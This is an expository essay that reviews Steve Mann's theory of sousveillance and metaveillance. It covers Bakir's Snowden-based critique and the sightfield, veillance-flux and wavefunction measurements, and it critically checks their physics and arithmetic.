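Mann's 2016 paper bases its argument for balance on engineering. *Humanistic intelligence* is his term for intelligence that arises when a person is part of a computer's feedback loop. The person can sense and act, and so can the machine, through sensors and actuators (parts that carry out actions, such as motors). The loop also requires the machine to sense the person, which Mann calls surveillance, and the person to sense the machine, which he calls sousveillance.

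Mann built an art installation, *Digital Lightswitch*, to show what a broken loop feels like. A single button turns a light on with one press and off with the next. He added a random delay of 3 to 5 seconds and made the switch ignore about 10 percent of presses, tuning both numbers to be as frustrating as possible. He calls devices like this "machines of malice". A visitor presses the button, sees nothing happen, and presses again, which usually turns the light off before it has come on. A single press works about 90 percent of the time, but if the switch drops presses independently, two quick presses leave the light on only about 18 percent of the time, because exactly one of them must register.

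The installation illustrates that people cannot control a machine well if they cannot see its state. The same is true of the machine-learning systems that Mann counts as surveillance. A person who wants to watch such a system in return needs to know what it has recorded and inferred, which a camera pointed at the computer would not reveal.

But the argument does not carry over easily from one person and one machine to a whole society, partly because the meaning of "surveillance" changes. In the feedback loop, it covers any sensing by a machine, including a toilet that flushes when someone stands up, while in the argument about power it means watching by an authority. The fact that a light switch needs to sense a finger does not show that a society needs police cameras.

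The switch is also designed to do what the person wants, which is to turn on the light, whereas a police force and the people who film it may want opposite things. Better feedback helps a visitor to the installation because pressing the button eventually works. Citizens can see police misconduct clearly and still have no way to stop it, so Mann and Ferenbok were right to include the power to change things in their account of equiveillance. A feedback loop also needs enough sensing in both directions, but the amounts don't have to be equal.

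### Where the recordings go

Bakir's objection comes from the documents that Edward Snowden leaked to journalists in 2013, which described how American and British agencies collected communications in bulk. The American program PRISM took data from the servers of companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple, and the British program TEMPORA tapped the fiber-optic cables that carry internet traffic.

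Citizens' own recordings travel through the same companies and cables. Someone who films a police officer and posts the video practices sousveillance, but the state can also learn from the upload who filmed it, where, and who their friends are. Bakir calls this arrangement the "veillant panoptic assemblage". The *assemblage* is the scattered data that companies collect, and *panoptic* refers to the state's ability to draw on it to watch and discipline people. DATA-PSST raises the same problem by asking when a selfie uploaded to the cloud stops being sousveillance.

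This undermines the geometry of Mann's compass, which puts surveillance and sousveillance at right angles because each could increase without the other. If every video from below also feeds the watchers above, the two rise together, and adding cameras below may never bring them into balance. The watchers' access to this video also endangers the people filming. Bakir notes that those who watch the powerful often need anonymity, which mass surveillance takes away. The Obama administration, for example, read journalists' personal emails to identify officials who had leaked to them.

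The objection is strongest for recordings that people upload to large companies. A video on a memory card, or one that its owner encrypts before storing, gives the state much less. Mann could have addressed this problem with his 2005 definition of sousveillance, which DATA-PSST quotes, because it covers processing, storing and transmitting a recording as well as capturing it, but the ratio of cameras omits what happens after capture.

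Bakir then graded Britain and the United States on Mann and Ferenbok's four conditions, two years after the leaks:

- **Changes to the system** did best. Apple and Google moved toward encrypting phones by default in September 2014, and WhatsApp announced end-to-end encryption that November, so that only the sender and recipient could read a message.
- **Participatory projects** made some progress. Official reviews consulted campaign groups and technology companies, and some took up their concerns. A British parliamentary committee heard three groups oppose bulk collection on principle and simply disagreed.
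- **Whistle-blower protection** was weak. The United States charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he was stranded in Russia.
- **Public debate** was also weak. The leaks started one, but politicians steered much of the press coverage away from human rights and the regulation of surveillance.

Bakir concluded that equiveillance was still a long way off. Her grade for participatory projects seems generous, since she ranks them among the strongest conditions after writing that it was unclear how far they had changed anything. The encryption result is also awkward for Mann, because the most successful response to the leaks reduced surveillance instead of balancing it. Encryption stops the state from watching and leaves people free to record and share, so it is univeillance, as Bakir says. Companies also had commercial reasons to offer encryption, since trade bodies expected the scandal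 to cost the American cloud industry $35 billion over three years.

Watching from below did change one law. In June 2015, after Snowden's leaks, Congress restricted the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, though not foreigners'. But Snowden had the help of newspapers with editors, technical experts and lawyers, not just a recording device and an internet connection. Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists involved, said the legal fees ran to millions of dollars. Bakir doubts that the documents would have had the same effect if Snowden had just posted them online.

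## Metaveillance: showing what cameras and microphones can sense

Comparing watching from above with watching from below requires knowing what the cameras can see, but a dark ceiling dome hides which way its lens points. Mann addresses this problem with *metaveillance*, the sensing of sensors and of their capacity to sense.

*Beyond the Metaverse* (Mann, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with speed traps. Police radar senses cars, a driver's radar detector senses the radar, and the police have a device that senses radar detectors. Cameras are harder to sense than radar, because a radar sends out radio waves and an ordinary camera only takes in light.

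### Painting the region a camera can see

In 2014 Mann proposed showing lights to a camera and checking whether its signal changes. The places where it does make up the camera's *sightfield*. His instrument is a wand with a row of lights, typically hundreds of them:

1. The lights show a test color, usually green, because most digital cameras have twice as many green pixels as red or blue ones.
2. A processor checks whether the camera responds to each light.
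3. The lights that caused a response change to another color, such as red, and glow in proportion to its strength.
4. Someone sweeps the wand through the room while a second camera takes a long exposure, which combines all the wand's positions in one picture.

Suppose the wand has eight lights, and the camera sees the third through sixth directly and the seventh reflected in a wet floor. Those five turn red and the other three stay green. After a full sweep, the photograph shows a red shape in the air that includes places the camera sees only by reflection.

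*All Reality* (Mann, Furness and colleagues, 2018) describes a cruder version from the 1970s with a single bulb. An amplifier picks up the camera's signal and powers the bulb with it. When the bulb enters the camera's view, it changes the signal. This makes the bulb brighter, which changes the signal further.

In his 2016 paper, Mann calls the alignment between such displays and the real sightfield "near perfect and instantaneous". Mann and Janzen (2014) are more modest in their patent application, *Feedback-based lightpainting, user-interface, data visualization, sensing, or interactive system, means, and apparatus*. They say that the bulb takes a fraction of a second to respond and reaches full brightness about halfway into the camera's view. Far from the camera, its trace becomes weak and sketchy. Because of the lag, a fast sweep would put the near edge of the sightfield in the wrong place.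 Steve Wright asked on the DATA-PSST! blog in 2016 whether a glimpse of a fast-moving camera would be enough. For the single bulb, the lag means that it probably would not.

How the wand detects a camera's coverage depends on who controls the camera. Owners can read the signal from their own cameras and map the coverage, perhaps to satisfy an insurer. When another party controls the camera, the person with the wand has to detect some response from outside, though not necessarily recover the picture. Mann compares this with sweeping a room for hidden microphones. If the camera does not exist yet, or gives no usable signal, a small stand-in camera takes its place. Mann and Janzen give the example of a bank manager who wants to see what a camera would cover before adding it to a cash machine.

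The stand-in is useful for planning, but someone has to point it the same way as the real camera, and the dome hides which way that is. A shopper therefore needs either the shop's cooperation or a way to detect the camera's response from outside. Even then, a wand that stays green could mean that the camera is pointing elsewhere or that the wand has missed the camera's response. The method seems most reliable for people who own the cameras.

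### Sight as light in reverse

Mann describes the sightfield as a "time-reversed lightfield". A lightfield is the light passing through each point of a space in each direction. With time reversed, a camera sends out rays of sight as a lamp sends out rays of light. Mann calls the particle of sight a "scoton", the opposite of a photon.

Cameras don't really emit scotons, but treating a camera as a source is useful because light can generally follow the same path in either direction. A line drawn from the lens to a mirror and on to someone's face is also a path that light takes from the face to the lens. Computer graphics programs use the same shortcut when they trace rays outward from an imaginary camera. Mann likens the scoton both to cold, which is the absence of heat, and to the positron. Cold is the better comparison, since positrons are real particles that physicists can detect.

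The reversal also fails in some rooms. In their 2015 paper *Sensory Flux from the Eye*, Janzen and Mann give the example of a rough white wall that reflects all the light falling on it. A camera facing the wall can register that the room has become brighter, but it cannot make out who is standing there, because the wall scrambles the image. They conclude that the optics of seeing is not simply the optics of light run backward, which is a fair correction to Mann's 2014 definition.

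### Veillance flux

A sightfield picture shows roughly where a camera can see but not how much detail it can capture. Janzen, who was Mann's doctoral student, worked with him on a measure of detail called *veillance flux*. Its unit is the *vixel*, the region of space that controls one pixel of the camera's picture. The flux through a surface is:

Φ = ∫ **V** · d**S**

Here **V** points along the line of sight, and its length is the number of vixels per square meter. The surface is divided into small patches, d**S**. A patch contributes fully if it faces the camera and not at all if it is edge-on.

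A camera with 2 million pixels that covers 4 square meters of wall from 2 meters away has a density of 500,000 vixels per square meter. At 4 meters, the same camera covers 16 square meters, so the density falls to 125,000, and a face that filled 20,000 pixels now fills 5,000. The total flux is still 2 million because the same pixels are spread over a larger area.

Janzen and Mann also measured the flux of a human eye. A screen flashed symbols at random positions for a fifth of a second. The test subject had to identify a character in the center, to show that they were looking straight ahead, and say which of two kinds of stimulus had appeared elsewhere. The task became harder after correct answers and easier after wrong ones, and the researchers looked for the difficulty at which correct and wrong answers were equally likely. The published map comes from one person, so it is better evidence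 that the method can work than of what a typical eye can see. But it connects the measure to something a person could distinguish.

They suggest that regulators could set limits on flux, such as a minimum for a pilot's attention to a control panel or a maximum for cameras in a private area. Mann makes the more political claim that measuring the flux that crosses from one authority's territory into another's lets one compare the amount of watching from above and from below in a place. In a shop, for example, one could draw a boundary along the counter and compare the flux from the shop's cameras onto customers with the flux from customers' cameras onto staff. This is much better than Mann's earlier ratio of camera numbers, because a phone in a pocket adds no flux and a sharp camera counts for more than a blurry one.

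But flux has a direction in space, not in a hierarchy. Someone still has to decide where the border runs and which side has authority. Waites (2015), in *A Veillance Ansatz*, a short essay on the nettime mailing list, tried to supply the missing part with an equation:

*E* = **V** · ∇*P*

*P* is social power, and ∇*P* points in the direction in which power increases fastest. If *E* is positive, the watching is directed at the more powerful, which is sousveillance. If *E* is negative, the watching is surveillance. Waites admits it is not obvious that power has a value at every point in space.

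Another problem with the equation is that equal watching in opposite directions cancels out, because Waites defines **V** as the sum of all the gazes passing through a point. A shop full of cameras on both sides of the counter, which is close to what Mann means by equiveillance, could score zero, the same as a shop with no cameras. It would be better to report the two flows separately.

### The veillance wavefunction

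In 2016 Mann added a quantity that is meant to indicate the chance of being observed. His *veillance wavefunction*, ψ, assigns a complex number to each point around a sensor. A complex number has a magnitude and a phase, which here means a position within a cycle. Mann borrows the idea from quantum mechanics and adds up the squared magnitude over time:

⟨ψ|ψ⟩ = ∫ |ψ|² d*t*

The result should increase as someone approaches the sensor. From far away, a face may fill less than one pixel, perhaps too little for a person watching the video or a machine-learning algorithm to recognize it as human. At a few pixels, they may be able to tell that someone is there and, closer still, who it is.

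Flux is a real-valued quantity with a direction that describes how much a sensor could detect. The wavefunction is complex-valued, and its magnitude is meant to indicate how likely the sensor is to detect someone. Mann says the wavefunction is not directly measurable, although captions in the same paper refer to "measured veillance wave functions". The integral also can't be a probability unless it is rescaled, because it keeps growing for as long as one measures and a probability cannot exceed 1.

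Mann next assumes that the function keeps its shape while traveling at speed *c*, and uses standard algebra to derive the ordinary wave equation, ∂²ψ/∂*t*² = *c*² ∂²ψ/∂*x*². Anything that travels without changing shape obeys this equation, so the derivation gives no reason to think that the chance of being recognized travels like a wave.

### Making a wave sit still

In 1974 Mann acquired an oscilloscope, an instrument that graphs electrical signals on a screen. It was about 40 years old, and the part that moved the dot sideways was broken, so the dot only went up and down. Mann waved the machine from side to side to spread the graph out. When he attached a microphone or antenna and used the right circuit, traveling waves seemed to stop moving.

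Take a loudspeaker that stays in one place and plays a pure tone. At distance *x* and time *t*, the sound wave is cos(ω*t* − *kx*), where ω sets how fast the wave oscillates and *k* = ω/*c* sets how tightly it is packed in space. A microphone moves along the line and picks up this wave. The circuit multiplies the microphone's signal by a copy of the original tone, cos(ω*t*). The product of two cosines equals half the cosine of their sum plus half the cosine of their difference, so:

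cos(ω*t* − *kx*) · cos(ω*t*) = ½ cos(2ω*t* − *kx*) + ½ cos(*kx*)

The first term on the right oscillates at twice the original frequency. A low-pass filter, which removes fast changes and keeps slow ones, takes it out and leaves:

½ cos(*kx*)

The expression no longer contains time, so the output depends only on the microphone's position and repeats once per wavelength. Mann calls this pattern a "sitting wave". It comes from a product and is still everywhere, whereas a standing wave, like the one on a guitar string, is the sum of waves moving in opposite directions and is still only at certain points.

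The oscilloscope weighed 40 pounds, which made it hard to move quickly, so Mann replaced it with a row of lights that he calls the Sequential Wave Imprinting Machine, or SWIM. An early version had 35 lamps and a later one had 600 LEDs. The row is perpendicular to its direction of travel, and the voltage of the filtered signal determines which light comes on, with higher voltages lighting those nearer the top. As the row moves, a long-exposure photograph records the wave at its actual size and in its actual place.

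When the microphone moves, the lights display the sound from the loudspeaker. For metaveillance, Mann keeps the microphone still and moves the loudspeaker along with the lights. He calls the resulting pattern the microphone's "metawave", a picture of its ability to sense sound. In the simple case above, the equation is the same either way, because it depends only on the distance between the loudspeaker and the microphone.

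### An amplifier for harmonics

A *lock-in amplifier* carries out the multiplication and filtering. It finds a weak signal in noise by comparing the signal with a reference of known frequency. Most sounds are not pure tones. A trumpet note, for example, also contains harmonics, which are multiples of its main frequency and give the wave its shape. A harmonic appears in the output only if the reference also contains it.

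Many modern lock-in amplifiers effectively use a pure tone as the reference, so they discard every harmonic. Some older ones use a square wave, which contains odd harmonics in decreasing amounts. The third has one-third the strength of the main frequency and the fifth has one-fifth, so these amplifiers pass the fifth harmonic at only 20 percent of its proper strength and distort the picture.

Mann built an amplifier whose reference weights all harmonics equally. Adding up equal harmonics produces a train of short pulses, so the amplifier in effect samples the wave at the same moment in every cycle. Mann compares it to a strobe light that makes a spinning fan look stationary. The solution is sensible and should be useful for displaying any repeating wave, including those unrelated to surveillance.

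### Checking the speed of sound

Mann gives a worked example with a 10,050 Hz tone. The lights moved 15 inches and showed 11 cycles of the microphone's metawave. Each cycle was therefore 15/11, or about 1.364 inches long, and the speed of sound is the wavelength multiplied by the frequency:

(15 / 11) × 10,050 ≈ 13,705 inches per second ≈ 348.1 meters per second

The expected speed at 25°C is 346.23 meters per second, so the error is about 0.5 percent.

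A second example, in *All Reality*, is less accurate than reported. A 5,000 Hz tone produced 21 cycles over 1.5 meters. Mann and colleagues rounded the wavelength to 7 centimeters, calculated a speed of 350 meters per second and reported an error of 0.86 percent against the expected 347. The unrounded wavelength, 7.14 centimeters, gives 357 meters per second and an error of about 3 percent, which is still good for a classroom demonstration. Counting only whole cycles could explain the error, since the expected speed implies about 21.6 cycles.

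Both examples confirm that the lights show the wavelength of sound correctly, but they do not test whether ψ indicates a chance of being observed. Its peaks and troughs certainly don't, because someone standing where cos(*kx*) is zero is no harder to hear than someone a quarter of a wavelength away, which at 10,050 Hz is less than a centimeter. Mann relies on the magnitude to indicate that chance, and says that it increases steadily toward the microphone. But one would expect the same of any sound source that comes closer, and whether a listener can make out the words also depends on background noise and how loudly the person speaks.

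A direct test would measure how often a listener or a program understood people speaking at various distances from a microphone, and compare the results with the magnitude of ψ. The paper reports no such test, although it describes a robot that found a live microphone hidden in a bookshelf. The eye experiment came closer to a direct test because it compared a measure of sight with what someone could report seeing.

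The case for a wavefunction is weaker still with cameras. Mann maps the magnitude using lights that glow when they are in a camera's view, and says that an algorithm can estimate the phase. The magnitude is close to the sightfield of 2014, and it is unclear what the phase would add for someone who wants to know whether they are on camera. Mann also acknowledges that the samples are sparse and that complete maps will need more research.

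Even a well-tested measure would not show what happens to a recording, because a camera that saves nothing can have the same sightfield as one that keeps everything for years. Bakir's concern about uploaded videos therefore applies here too. In an example from Waites, Alex films Larry at dinner and stores the video on a server belonging to the more powerful Gerald, who can then use it to watch Larry. To count this, Waites would have to trace every route by which information could get from Larry to Gerald, and a wand in the dining room could not trace those routes.

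### Later work

Janzen developed flux further in his University of Toronto thesis, *Extended Intelligence and Mediated Reality Veillametrics*, which covers how the capacity to sense is reflected, refracted and scattered, and how to measure and display it. He and Mann hoped that people would eventually see it through augmented-reality glasses. According to *Reciprocal Veillance: Seeing Who's Seeing You*, a 2015 account of a workshop they taught at Stanford, measuring and displaying it in real time was "not quite there yet".

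Mann has since presented the equipment mainly as a way to make invisible things visible. In 2018 he and his co-authors recommended it for teaching physics to children. In 2022 Mann and colleagues suggested using it to check the sensors of self-driving cars and to look at the magnetic fields inside pump motors. Checking car sensors is a promising use because carmakers can read their own sensors directly instead of having to detect a response from outside.

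Mann, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat metaveillance as historical background in *Advancing Technology for Humanity and Earth (+Water+Air)*. They mention its invention in 1974 but write mostly about eyeglasses with built-in AI, and they report no new measurement of the wavefunction. They also promote "mersivity", Mann's term for technology that connects people to each other and to their surroundings. In January 2026, Mann, Cooper and others published a magazine article on wearable AI titled *Mersivity*.

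Others have worked on the simpler task of detecting whether a camera is present. Nichols (2026) reports in *Ottawa tech worker builds app to detect nearby smart glasses* that Marcos Rezende built an app to alert people that someone nearby might be discreetly recording them.
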